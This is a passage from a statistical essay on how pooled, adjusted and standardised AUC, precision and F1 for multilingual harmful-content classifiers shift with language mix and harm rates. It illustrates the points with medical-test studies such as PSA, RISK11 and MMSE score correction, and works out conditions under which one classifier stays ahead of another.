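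When harm is rare, nearly all texts are benign, so the benign mix is almost the same as the traffic mix. The harmful mix can be very different. If the harm rate in B rose to 10%, B's share of benign texts would fall only from 19.8% to 18.4%, but its share of harmful texts would rise from 80% to 96%.

If both languages have the same harm rate, the harmful and benign mixes both equal the traffic mix, and the pooled AUC stays between 0.897 and 0.921 for every split of traffic between A and B. The large changes in pooled AUC in this example occur only when harm rates differ between the languages.

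Harm rates are also harder to measure than traffic. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe the same difficulty in hospital data, where researchers often record untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less often, its missed cases count as negatives and the disease looks rarer in that group than it is. Something similar would happen on a platform whose reviewers cover B less thoroughly than A. If they found every harmful text in A but only a random quarter of those in B, the records would show 80 harmful texts in each language. The estimated mix of harmful texts would then be even, and the pooled AUC would come out at 0.93 instead of 0.95.

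### When separation differs between languages

The adjusted AUC (AAUC) leaves out all comparisons between languages, so for A and B it is 0.921 in all three mixes. It stays the same only because the two languages have the same AUC.

Take a language D in which harmful texts score N(2,1), as in A, and benign texts score N(1,1), as in B. The means are one point apart and the AUC within D is 0.760. The AAUC and the pooled AUC for A and D now respond to different parts of the mix:

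| Harmful texts in A | Benign texts in A | AAUC | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.905 | 0.841 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.776 | 0.841 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.841 | 0.905 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.841 | 0.776 |

The pooled AUC does not change with the language mix of the harmful texts here, because harmful texts have the same score distribution in both languages. In general, it depends on the language mix of both the harmful and the harmless texts.

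The AAUC's dependence on the harmful mix can complicate monitoring. A coordinated hate campaign in D could move most of the harmful texts into that language within days while the traffic shares barely change. The AAUC would fall from 0.905 towards 0.776, even though the classifier performed exactly as before in each language. The lower figure would correctly reflect that more of the harm was now in a language where the classifier is weak, but an operator who watched only the AAUC might think that the classifier had broken.

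### Choosing the weights for a headline figure

A developer who wants to publish one number has to choose some weights, and the choice can matter more than many improvements to the model. For A and D, with 90% of harmful texts and half of benign texts in A, the candidates give the following results:

| Headline figure | Weights | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUC | Harmful and benign mixes of the test data | 0.841 |
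| AAUC | Harmful mix of the test data | 0.905 |
| Equal-weight average | The same for every language | 0.841 |
| Worst group | All on the language with the lowest AUC | 0.760 |
| Standardised AUC | A declared mix, here 70% A and 30% D | 0.873 |

The pooled AUC is the right choice when a single ranking covers all the groups. If human moderators work through one queue in order of score, they will see a benign text in D before a harmful text in A whenever the benign text scores higher. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* likewise recommends pooled figures for scores that rank examples across groups, and an average of within-group AUCs for scores that only rank examples inside each group. Even for a shared queue, the pooled figure is valid only for a mix of groups like that of the test data.

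The AAUC gives every harmful text the same weight, so it suits a system that sets a threshold for each language to catch as much harmful text as possible overall. Its weakness is that languages with few harmful texts barely affect it. If 1% of harmful texts are in a language where the classifier does no better than chance, and the AUC is 0.921 in every other language, the AAUC is still 0.917.

An equal-weight average of the per-language AUCs gives a small language the same influence as a large one, so it does not change when the share of traffic in each language changes. It does depend on which languages the developer tests, and adding languages with above-average AUCs would raise it. It also gives full weight to AUCs that the developer may have estimated from very few texts.

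Reporting the worst-group figure best protects users of neglected languages, but the figure tends to be too low when there are many groups. Suppose a classifier has a true AUC of 0.90 in each of 17 languages, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The lowest of the 17 estimates will be about 0.86 on average, by chance alone. A developer with more languages will therefore tend to report a lower worst-group figure than one with fewer, even if their classifiers are equally good.

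Standardisation fixes the weights in advance, as health statisticians do when they compare death rates between countries using one standard age distribution. Liu, Mao and Wang (2025), in *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Generalization and Cross-Study Benchmarking*, recommend naming a target population before estimating an AUC, so that different studies' results refer to the same population. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* adds that the choice of mixes needs an outside justification, because picking a convenient mix after seeing the results changes the claim. Any declared mix is somewhat arbitrary, but two developers who use the same one can compare their figures. That comparison doesn't show whether one classifier still outperforms the other under other mixes.

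Standardisation also helps interpret a drop in accuracy. de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues (2020), in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the interpretation of predictive performance*, propose it for medical models tested in several studies, to tell whether performance changes because the patient mix differs or because the model is wrong for the new patients. If a classifier's AUC falls on a new platform but recovers after reweighting to the old mix, the mix explains the fall. If it does not recover, the scores within the groups have changed.

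Sudjianto and Liu suggest reporting measures whose overall value is the average of the group values, weighted by each group's share of the texts. One example is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of harm and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for benign). These measures have no cross-group terms, but their overall values still change when the traffic changes.

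Reporting a standardised AUC alongside a table of the group figures seems the best compromise, since readers can use the table to apply other weights. Medical statisticians would ask for more than an AUC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends four things as essential to report: the AUC, a plot comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, a measure of clinical utility, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome class. If a moderation team published that last plot for each language, outsiders could estimate error rates for any mix of languages and any threshold.

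### False alarms, precision and F1

The overall error rates at a threshold also depend on the mix. At the common threshold of 1.645, the FPR is 5% in A and 26% in B. The overall FPR is therefore 9% if benign traffic is 80% A and 20% B, and 22% if the split is reversed. A platform that moves from the first mix to the second by expanding in countries where people write in B will see its false alarm rate more than double, even though nothing has changed for any individual writer.

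Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the mix in a further way, through the overall amount of harm:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

A classifier with a TPR of 64% and an FPR of 5% has a precision of 93% on a test set that is half harmful. If 1% of 100,000 messages are harmful, it flags 640 harmful messages and 4,950 benign ones, and its precision is 11%. If 0.1% are harmful, it flags 64 harmful messages and 4,995 benign ones, and its precision is 1.3%. *Accurate and Robust Genomic Prediction of Celiac Disease Using Statistical Learning* gives the general rule for medical tests that precision in a dataset matches precision in the population only if the disease is equally common in both.

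Precision is therefore a poor measure for comparing groups. With the traffic from the 0.95 case and a common threshold of 1.645, the results in each language are as follows:

| Language | Harmful texts flagged | Benign texts flagged | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 of 80 | 3,996 of 79,920 | 5% | 1.3% |
| B | 292 of 320 | 5,107 of 19,680 | 26% | 5.4% |

The classifier's flags are four times as likely to be correct in B, but only because B has a higher harm rate. Precision therefore makes the classifier seem to treat writers in B better, even though a harmless message there is five times as likely to be flagged.

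The formula for precision uses the test set's TPR and FPR, so it is correct only if those rates are the same in real traffic. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) provides code for this assumption and two alternatives, which can give very different precisions. For example, suppose half the test set is harmful, the TPR there is 64%, the FPR is 5%, and 1% of real traffic is harmful. Constant error rates give a precision of 11%. The first alternative instead holds constant the precision and the share of unflagged texts that are harmful. Precision would then stay at 93%, but 27% of unflagged texts would be harmful, which is impossible when only 1% of all texts are. The second alternative applies a common change to the odds of several quantities, including the precision and the share of texts that are flagged, and gives a precision of 31% and an implied FPR of 1.3%.

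A lower FPR in real traffic is plausible because benchmark designers often choose benign texts that resemble harmful ones, whereas most ordinary messages are easy to recognise as harmless. The calculated 11% therefore applies to traffic that is as hard to classify as the test set, and operators should check the FPR on a sample of real benign messages.

F1 inherits this dependence on the amount of harm. In terms of the two error rates,

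F1 = 2 × p × TPR / (p × (1 + TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR)

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, F1 is 0.89 if 45% of the texts are harmful and 0.84 if 29% are. At a more realistic 1%, it is 0.15. A five-point gap in F1 between two benchmarks, or between two languages on one benchmark, may therefore reflect only a difference in the share of harmful texts. The pooled AUC, by contrast, does not change with that share, as long as the mix of texts within the harmful class and within the benign class stays the same.

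### Estimating the AUC for another population

A developer with labelled test data can forecast the AUC for a platform with a different mix by putting the platform's weights into the decomposition. For A and B, a balanced test set supplies the four component AUCs. The pooled AUC on that test set is 0.90, and the platform's weights give a forecast of 0.95. Equivalently, the developer can weight each harmful text by its language's share of harmful texts on the platform divided by that language's share of harmful texts in the test set, do the same for benign texts, and compute the AUC from the weighted pairs.

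Both calculations assume that, within each language, the scores of harmful texts have the same distribution in the two places, and so do the scores of benign texts. Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025) call this a group-label shift in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*. The more familiar assumption of label shift is stricter because it requires harmful texts as a whole to have the same distribution in both places, so their mix of languages cannot change.

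Medical researchers often make a different assumption, known as covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes but people with the same characteristics have the same risk. Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, use it to estimate an AUC for a target population in which they know the patients' characteristics but not who falls ill. There are three ways to do this:

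- The outcome-model method uses the labelled data to estimate each target person's risk, m. It then counts all pairs of people in the target sample, weighting each pair by the chance that the first person is ill and the second healthy, m_i × (1 − m_j).
- The weighting method keeps the labelled people and gives more weight to those who resemble the target population.
- The doubly robust method combines the two, and gives the right answer in large samples if either the risk model or the weights are correct.

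Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024) extended these methods to several studies and to other measures of accuracy in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*. They applied the methods to a model that predicts whether a current or former smoker will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. The labelled data came from two screening trials. The target population was everyone in the United States who met one trial's entry criteria, represented by 219 people in a national health survey. These people had smoked for longer than the trial participants and had more chronic illness.

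| | Screening trials | Estimate for the target population |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.700 | 0.689 |
| TPR | 61% | 84% |
| FPR | 33% | 59% |

The AUC barely changed, but the FPR at the same threshold nearly doubled. One would expect this if the scores of both sick and healthy people rose, as in language B. Checking only the AUC before moving a classifier to a new platform could therefore miss a large rise in false positives. The target figures are estimates because the survey did not record who developed cancer, but the three methods gave closely matching results.

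The covariate shift assumption is a bad fit for most safety benchmarks if the covariates are the score and the language. Benchmark designers decide how many harmful texts to include, so the chance that a text with a given score is harmful is different in real traffic. In language A, a text that scores 1.645 has a 78% chance of being harmful if half of all texts are harmful, but a 0.4% chance if 0.1% are. An outcome model trained on the benchmark would greatly overestimate how much of the real traffic is harmful.

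Steingrimsson and colleagues offer a correction for when the overall disease rate in the target population is known. They multiply everyone's odds of disease by one factor, chosen so that the average risk matches the known rate. In content moderation, one factor is not enough if harm rates have changed by different amounts in different languages. Cheng and colleagues' model allows the factor to vary by group.

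Cheng and colleagues also estimate the changes in mix without any labels from the target. In a simplified version for language B, the classifier flags 26.0% of benign texts and 91.2% of harmful ones at a threshold of 1.645, so if it flags 27.0% of all the platform's texts in B, about 1.6% of them must be harmful. This estimate depends on a difference of one percentage point. If the true FPR on the platform were 27.0%, none of the texts would be harmful. A higher threshold makes it easier to tell whether the extra flags come from harmful texts or a higher FPR, since at a score of 4 the classifier flags 0.13% of benign texts and 16% of harmful ones. But then the developer needs to know the extreme upper tail of the benign scores very accurately. For rare harms, labelling a random sample of high-scoring texts is probably safer.

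Reweighting also cannot make up for a lack of data. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful texts, of which only 50 are in B, and the developer wants the AUC for a platform where B has 80% of the harmful texts. Each of the 50 must count 16 times, and the weighted sample is only about as informative as 78 equally weighted texts. With many covariates, the weights also become uncertain, and *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that the method can perform poorly when the model used to estimate them is inaccurate.

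The platform needs to provide less data. Liu and colleagues show how to choose weights using only summary figures for the target population. A platform could therefore publish its traffic shares and estimated harm rates by language without releasing any messages, and outside researchers could calculate the AUC for that mix from their own test data.

All of these estimates can fail if harmful or benign texts within a language change, for instance when users adopt new slang. Checking for this fully requires labels from the platform. Steingrimsson, Robertson and colleagues, in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, make the same point about the medical assumption and recommend examining how violations would affect the results. A developer could do this for A and B by assuming that harmful texts on the platform score half a point lower than those in the test set. The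 AUC within each language would then be 0.856 instead of 0.921, and the pooled AUC would be 0.91 instead of the forecast 0.95.

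## Evidence from medical tests

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein that doctors measure in the blood to screen men for prostate cancer. PSA levels tend to rise with age even in healthy men, and prostate cancer also becomes more common with age. In an ordinary sample, the pooled ROC curve therefore overstates PSA's accuracy because the men with cancer are older. Janes and Pepe tested their covariate-adjusted curve (AROC) on PSA measurements from the Physicians' Health Study, where the choice of participants made the pooled curve understate PSA's accuracy instead.

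The study was a randomised trial of aspirin and beta-carotene among 22,071 American male doctors aged 40 to 84 in 1982. Researchers stored a blood sample from each man when he enrolled, and later measured PSA in the samples of 429 men who developed prostate cancer within 12 years. For each man with cancer, they also tested samples from three men without the disease who were within a year of his age, giving 1,287 controls. Most of the diagnoses came before PSA screening was common, so PSA results can have had little influence on who was diagnosed.

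The ROC curve hardly varied with age, so the AROC describes the test fairly well for men of any age in the study. With age-specific thresholds that flagged 2.5% of the controls, PSA detected 18% of the cancers (95% interval 14% to 23%). With thresholds that flagged 5%, it detected 27% (23% to 32%). A test no better than chance would have detected 2.5% and 5% of the cancers. Because up to 12 years passed between the blood sample and the diagnosis, the figures measure how well PSA predicts cancer more than how well it detects an existing tumour.

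### Why matching does not replace adjustment

Age still affects the pooled ROC curve when controls are matched to cases by age, because the curve compares every case with every control. For example, it compares a 50-year-old with cancer to healthy 75-year-old men, many of whom have high PSA for other reasons. Matching makes these difficult comparisons as common as those between an older case and a younger control, which PSA usually ranks correctly. In an unmatched sample, the easier comparisons are far more common.

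Suppose that PSA behaved like the classifier in languages A and B, with younger men in place of A and older men in place of B. The AUC is then 0.921 within each age group. If older men make up 80% of the cases and 20% of the controls, the pooled AUC is 0.954. Matching on age raises older men's share of the controls to 80%. Pairs of an older case and a younger control then fall from 64% to 16% of the total, pairs of a younger case and an older control rise from 4% to 16%, and the pooled AUC drops to 0.905. The adjusted AUC (AAUC) is 0.921 in both designs. Janes, Longton and Pepe describe the same reversal for a study at several centres, where the pooled curve is too high if the proportion of cases differs between centres and too low if it is the same at every centre.

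The pooled curve from matched data can lie above the adjusted one, as it does for the classifier that is perfect in one language and useless in another. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* gives a proof of its broader rule that this cannot happen. The proof fails because it combines each group's curve with the false positive rates of all the groups, whereas the pooled curve combines each group's curve only with that group's own rate. The two calculations give the same result when all groups share a curve, as men of different ages nearly do for PSA.

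Janes and Pepe, in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, find that matching is often the most statistically efficient way to choose controls by their characteristics, provided the analysis then adjusts for the matching variables. But when controls are matched to cases on age, age no longer predicts cancer in the sample, so researchers have great difficulty working out how much PSA adds to what a doctor could already predict from a patient's age. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* warns that matching also makes controls resemble cases in everything associated with the matching factor, so a valid marker can look weak.

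### Body mass index and a tuberculosis test

The same paper on Bayesian inference measures how far adjustment can lower a figure in an ordinary, unmatched sample. It uses a survey of 2,840 people aged 18 to 85 in Galicia, in north-western Spain, and asks how well body mass index (BMI) identifies people with at least two of four risk factors for cardiovascular disease: raised triglycerides, low HDL cholesterol, high blood pressure and high fasting glucose. Of the participants, 691 had two or more. The analysis adjusts for age in the separate figures for women and men, and for both age and gender in the combined figure:

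| | Pooled AUC (95% interval) | Adjusted AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.766 (0.747 to 0.783) | 0.667 (0.639 to 0.695) |
| Women | 0.800 (0.772 to 0.826) | 0.684 (0.642 to 0.724) |
| Men | 0.725 (0.696 to 0.751) | 0.661 (0.624 to 0.696) |

More than a third of BMI's apparent advantage over chance disappears after adjustment. Older people tend to have both a higher BMI and more risk factors, so the pooled figure partly reflects BMI's ability to distinguish older people from younger ones.

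In the rows for women and men, BMI seems clearly more accurate for women before adjustment for age, by 7.5 points. After adjustment, the gap is 2.3 points and the intervals overlap widely. A separate AUC for each group can thus mislead if another covariate, here age, affects the results within the groups. A comparison between languages could go wrong in the same way if, say, the harmful texts in one language were mostly long forum posts and the benign ones short replies. The adjusted figure for women is an average across ages, and BMI's accuracy for them falls steadily until about age 70, while for men it stays roughly constant.

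The adjusted thresholds also depended heavily on the statistical model, which matters to an operator who wants to use such thresholds. A flexible model and a simple linear model of BMI in people without the risk factors gave similar adjusted curves for the whole sample. But the thresholds meant to give a 30% false positive rate at each age differed greatly between the two models. Checks of the fit favoured the flexible model.

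Adjustment made no difference in a large study of RISK11, a blood test for tuberculosis that measures the activity of 11 genes and gives a score from 0 to 100. In *The effect of host factors on discriminatory performance of a transcriptomic signature*, Mulenga, Fiore-Gartland and colleagues (2022) analysed 2,923 HIV-negative adults from five sites in South Africa. Of these, 74 had tuberculosis at the start and another 56 developed it within 15 months. The trial had deliberately enrolled a larger share of people with high scores, so the researchers weighted participants to represent everyone eligible.

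Among people without tuberculosis, scores were about 6 points lower in men than in women, 4 points higher in people with flu-like symptoms and 13 points higher in those with night sweats. Yet the AUC for existing tuberculosis was 0.72 both before and after adjustment for these and other factors. The shifts were statistically significant but small compared with the spread of scores. In people without tuberculosis, the middle half of scores ranged from 8 to 75. Fewer than 1% of these people had night sweats, the symptom with the largest shift. Men and smokers were both overrepresented among the cases, but their effects were in opposite directions, with lower scores in men and slightly higher scores in smokers.

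Cough had a different effect, because it changed the scores of people with tuberculosis:

| | People with a cough | People without a cough |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis cases | 12 | 62 |
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Threshold of 60 for everyone: TPR | 100% | 28% |
| Threshold of 60 for everyone: FPR | 11% | 9% |
| Separate thresholds of 76 and 26: TPR | 100% | 60% |
| Separate thresholds of 76 and 26: FPR | 8% | 25% |

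With one threshold for everyone, the two groups had similar false positive rates, but the test missed nearly three quarters of the cases without a cough. A lower threshold caught more of them but also produced many more false positives, as it does in any group where the test separates cases from non-cases poorly. The 100% figure comes from only 12 cases, and its 95% interval extends down to 74%. Mulenga and colleagues suggest that people with a cough tend to have more severe disease, which is easier to detect. The nearest equivalent in moderation may be the difference between open and veiled hate. If one language has more veiled hate, a classifier will appear less accurate in that language even if it handles the language itself perfectly well.

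The study also shows how adjusting for covariates differs from adding them to the test. For tuberculosis that developed over the following 15 months, the RISK11 blood test alone had an AUC of 0.56. A model with BMI, smoking and previous tuberculosis reached 0.74 without RISK11 and 0.76 with it. Someone who saw only the 0.76 might credit RISK11 with accuracy that came almost entirely from the other three factors. Mulenga and colleagues fitted and tested these models on the same people, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

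### The case for leaving scores uncorrected

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether to correct tests of memory and reasoning for a person's age and education. The usual correction subtracts the average score of healthy people of the same age and education and divides by their standard deviation. A cruder correction, sometimes used with the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), gives an extra point to people with 12 years of education or less. Supporters expect correction to remove noise and so make impairment easier to detect. But Piccininni, Rohmann and colleagues (2023), in *Should Cognitive Screening Tests Be Corrected for Age and Education?*, list several studies in which corrected scores did no better than raw ones, or did worse.

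González-Pérez, Stensrud and Piccininni (2026), in *On the Choice of Using Raw or Demographically-Corrected Scores*, prove when this will happen. Correction leaves every group's ROC curve as it was and only changes where each group lies on its curve when everyone faces the same cut-off. If the correction works as intended, the ROC curve of the corrected scores is the AROC, and the theorem is in effect a comparison of the AROC with the pooled curve. At a given overall false positive rate, raw scores detect at least as many cases if three conditions hold:

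- Within every group, a more abnormal score is always stronger evidence of the disease. This is the same as requiring concave group curves.
- The correction gives healthy people in all groups the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same false positive rate.
- The groups in which the raw cut-off causes more false alarms are also the groups in which a person scoring exactly at that cut-off is more likely to have the disease.

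The last condition is the one that may fail. Correction takes flags away from groups with many false alarms and gives them to groups with few. That is a bad exchange if the people who lose their flags are more likely to be ill than those who gain them. In the notation used for the pooled curve, with v_g as group g's share of healthy people, t as the overall false positive rate and FPR_g as group g's rate at the raw cut-off, the theorem states that

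raw TPR − corrected TPR ≥ Σ v_g × L_g × (FPR_g − t)

Here L_g compares how common it is for people with the disease and for healthy people to be in group g and score right at the cut-off. The differences FPR_g − t average zero across all healthy people. If L_g is larger in groups where the difference is positive, the sum cannot be negative, and raw scores perform at least as well.

Languages A and B show how large the effect can be. Suppose that 80% of the harmful texts are in B and 80% of the benign ones in A, and that the operator accepts an overall false positive rate of 5%. The table compares a common threshold, thresholds corrected for language, and the best possible rule, which combines the score with the language's harm rate:

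| Rule | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | FPR in A | FPR in B | All harmful texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2% | 16% | 77% |
| Corrected score | 1.645 | 2.645 | 5% | 5% | 64% |
| Score and harm rate combined | 2.23 | 1.85 | 1% | 20% | 78% |

A score of 2 is 7.4 times as strong as evidence of harm in A as in B, because benign texts in A rarely score so high. But before the score is considered, the odds that a text is harmful are 16 times higher in B. A text that scores 2 is therefore more likely to be harmful if it is in B. The condition holds, and correction lowers detection by 13 points. The best rule even gives B the lower threshold, although B's benign texts already score higher.

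The result changes when harm rates differ less between the groups. González-Pérez and colleagues also prove a reverse theorem, which here guarantees that corrected scores do at least as well as raw scores whenever harm is no more common in B than in A. The original theorem guarantees that raw scores do at least as well as corrected scores once the odds of harm in B are at least 7.4 times those in A. Between these limits, the two have to be compared by calculation. With benign traffic split 80 to 20 and an overall false positive rate of 5%, raw scores do better from an odds ratio of about 2.7.

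Healthy older people score lower on cognitive tests than healthy younger people, so a low score is weaker evidence of dementia in an older person. Dementia is also much more common in old age, so age itself helps predict it. If the second effect outweighs the first, correcting scores for age makes the test less accurate overall.

González-Pérez and colleagues checked this on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short cognitive test on which low scores suggest impairment. Their data came from OASIS-3, an American collection of brain-imaging studies. They used 1,317 participants, of whom about 28% had some impairment according to a clinical rating, and divided them into four age groups. For each cut-off they estimated the right-hand side of the inequality, which is the least that raw scores must gain in TPR over age-corrected ones:

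| Flag scores up to | Unimpaired people flagged | Minimum gain from raw scores, in points of TPR | Lower 95% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5% | 6.2 | −1.8 |
| 26 | 5.2% | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| 27 | 10.0% | −1.2 | −9.1 |
| 28 | 20.9% | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| 29 | 51.2% | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The gain is statistically significant only at cut-offs of 28 and 29, where the test flags a fifth and a half, respectively, of the people without impairment. A negative figure, as at 27, doesn't mean that corrected scores are better, because the true gain can be well above the minimum. In the example with languages A and B, the minimum is about 5 points and the true gain is 13. González-Pérez and colleagues found raw scores superior at every false positive rate when they assumed normally distributed scores that change linearly with age. But nearly half of the unimpaired participants had the maximum score of 30,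 and a normal distribution describes such scores poorly. The theorem holds, but the evidence that it matters for the MMSE at a cut-off with few false alarms is only suggestive.

### The reply from fairness

Supporters of correction answer that they care less about overall accuracy than about not labelling healthy people as demented because they are old or had little schooling. The theorem does not refute this. González-Pérez and colleagues accept that a well-designed correction equalises false positive rates. *Consequences of age and education correction of cognitive screening tests* (Wischmann, Logroscino and colleagues, 2024) simulated the MoCA in Italy and found that raw scores were more accurate overall, while corrected scores performed more evenly across groups. *Enhanced diagnostic accuracy for neurocognitive disorders*, a clinical study of the same test, found no difference in AUC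 between raw and corrected scores, but correction reduced false alarms and raw scores missed fewer cases.

Correction also equalises detection in special cases, such as when a covariate shifts all scores by the same amount, but not in general. González-Pérez and colleagues also consider a stricter standard: a person's chance of being flagged should stay the same if the test were changed to demand less schooling or better suit older people, for instance by using simpler words or providing a hearing aid. In OASIS-3, they found that raw MMSE scores at a cut-off of 26 fail this standard for age. They found no evidence that age-corrected scores fail it, but this does not show that those scores meet it.

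The two sides are therefore answering different questions, and the table for languages A and B shows both answers. Raw scores catch 77% of harmful texts instead of 64%, but they flag innocent writers in B seven times as often as those in A. As with the choice between equal false alarms and equal misses, much depends on what happens after a flag. An older person with a low MMSE score gets a fuller examination, which may well benefit them. A writer whose harmless post is removed gets no benefit and is penalised for the behaviour of other people who use the same language.

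Separate thresholds may also be impractical. Mulenga and colleagues expect that several cut-offs for RISK11 would make results harder to interpret and hinder the test's use in the field, even though cough is easy to ask about. This matters less in moderation, because software can automatically apply a different threshold to each language.

### From blood tests to text classifiers

The theorem and the lesson about matching apply to any score, including a text classifier's. A benchmark with the same translated conversations in every language can measure how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless conversations within each language. But this matching makes the harm rate the same in every language, so language cannot predict harm in the benchmark. The benchmark therefore cannot be used to estimate how much a classifier would gain from knowing the language on a platform where harm rates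 differ between languages.

Medical tests are a less reliable guide to the size of the problem in safety classifiers. Sex shifted RISK11 scores by 6 points out of 100, whereas the open toxicity classifier tested by Sabadin and colleagues gave harmless sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a shift that large, adjustment can't be expected to make as little difference as it did for RISK11.

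A more basic difference is that a PSA test does not take the patient's age as an input, whereas a text classifier's input includes the language itself. Age affects the measured PSA concentration only through the patient's body. But if harmful examples were more common in B than in A in the classifier's training data, it can learn to give every text in B a higher score. Its supposedly raw score then already combines content and harm rate, like the last rule in the table for A and B, and correcting it removes information that the classifier has learned to use.

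Whether removing that information is a mistake depends on whether it is still true where the classifier runs. Suppose an operator takes the three rules from that table to a platform with the same benign traffic but equal harm rates in both languages, so that 80% of the harmful texts are now in A. The overall false positive rate stays at 5% for each rule, but detection changes:

| Rule | Caught where 80% of harmful texts are in B | Caught where 80% of harmful texts are in A |
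|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 77% | 57% |
| Corrected score | 64% | 64% |
| Score and harm rate combined | 78% | 50% |

The combined rule goes from best on the first platform to worst on the second because it still treats cases in language B as more likely to be harmful. The corrected score catches 64% of harmful cases on both platforms because it separates them from harmless ones equally well in each language. An operator who knows the harm rates and can update the thresholds when they change loses accuracy by using the correction. An operator who has to rely on the harm rates in someone else's training data is probably better off with it, even before considering fairness.

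Patients also cannot change their age to get a more lenient threshold, whereas writers can switch languages, mix two in one message or have software translate a prompt. However, developers can retrain a classifier that separates harmful from benign text poorly in one language, while doctors using PSA can only adjust the threshold or look for another marker.

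## Whether one classifier stays ahead of another when the mix changes

A platform choosing between two safety classifiers may compare them on one benchmark and buy the one with the higher AUC. But its traffic will have a different mix of languages than the benchmark, and the other classifier may have the higher AUC on that mix.

Accuracy has a milder form of this problem. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) changed the composition of language-model benchmarks, which moved a typical model's accuracy by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean and reversed some comparisons between models. But accuracy is an average over separate questions, so a model that is more accurate on every type of question stays ahead whatever the mix. A classifier with a higher AUC in every language can still have a lower pooled AUC, because the pooled AUC also compares harmful texts in one language with benign texts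 in another.

In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Mahtab Movahhedrad, Hamidreza Hasani Balyani and Seyed Pouyan Mousavi Davoudi (November 2026) work out when one classifier's lead in AUC over another holds at every mix. As an example of how a lead can fail, suppose X is the classifier from the running example, which scores texts one point higher in language B than in language A. Another classifier, Y, separates the classes slightly less well but scores both languages alike, with benign texts at N(0,1) and harmful ones at N(1.9,1).

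| Harmful text from | Benign text from | AUC of X | AUC of Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.921 | 0.910 | +0.011 |
| B | B | 0.921 | 0.910 | +0.011 |
| B | A | 0.983 | 0.910 | +0.073 |
| A | B | 0.760 | 0.910 | −0.150 |

X is better than Y in both languages. But when the languages have equal traffic and equal harm rates, Y has the higher pooled AUC, 0.910 against 0.897. X has the higher pooled AUC only when one language has more than about 87% of the traffic.

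### The condition for two groups

Let q_g again be group g's share of traffic, π_g its harm rate and p the overall harm rate. If d_gh is X's lead on pairs of a harmful text from g and a benign text from h, then

X's pooled lead = Σ_g Σ_h q_g × q_h × π_g × (1 − π_h) × d_gh / (p × (1 − p))

The denominator is always positive, so the numerator decides who is ahead. Every term in it multiplies two traffic shares, which makes it a quadratic form. With two groups it becomes

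a × q₁² + 2b × q₁q₂ + c × q₂²

where a = π₁(1 − π₁)d₁₁ and c = π₂(1 − π₂)d₂₂ come from the leads within each group, and 2b = π₁(1 − π₂)d₁₂ + π₂(1 − π₁)d₂₁ comes from the pairs between groups. X is at least level with Y at every split of the traffic exactly when

a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and b + √(ac) ≥ 0

X must do at least as well within each group, and any net loss on the pairs between groups must be no larger than the geometric mean of its two within-group leads. This is because the quadratic form equals (√a × q₁ − √c × q₂)² + 2(b + √(ac)) × q₁q₂. At the split where √a × q₁ = √c × q₂, the squared term is zero, so the sign depends only on the second term.

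With equal harm rates we can drop the common factor, so a and c are both 0.011 and b is −0.039. The sum b + √(ac) is −0.028, and X fails.

The groups' harm rates can change which classifier is ahead. If 0.1% of texts in A and 1.6% in B are harmful, pairs with a harmful text from B and a benign one from A are about 16 times as common as pairs with a harmful text from A and a benign one from B. X does very well on the more common pairs, so it stays ahead however traffic is split between A and B. If the harm rates are swapped, Y is ahead unless A has less than 0.5% or more than 93% of the traffic.

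The condition assumes that each group's harm rate stays fixed while the traffic shares change. Movahhedrad and colleagues also consider harmful and benign mixes that can vary independently. To stay ahead, X must then win or tie in every row of the table, which is much harder. This stricter test is probably more appropriate for a platform whose harm rates differ from the benchmark's in unknown ways.

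### A reversal that two-group checks miss

A buyer can compare two classifiers on every language and every mix of two languages and still not know which is ahead on a mix of three. In an example from Movahhedrad and colleagues, half the texts in each of three groups are harmful. Classifier J gives benign texts in the three groups scores of 4, 8 and 12, and harmful texts 5, 9 and 13. Classifier K gives every benign text a score of 0. In every group, it gives a harmful text 1 with probability 17/24 and −1 otherwise.

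K ranks 17 of every 24 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.708 at every mix. J is perfect within each group, but it orders texts from different groups by group alone. When the groups are equally common, there are nine equally common kinds of pair. J ranks the three within-group kinds correctly, and also the three in which the harmful text comes from the higher-scoring group. It gets the remaining three wrong, for an AUC of 6/9. In general,

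AUC of J = ½ + ½ × Σ q_g²

| Traffic shares | AUC of J | AUC of K | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 0.708 | J |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.750 | 0.708 | J |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.720 | 0.708 | J |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.690 | 0.708 | K |
| A third each | 0.667 | 0.708 | K |

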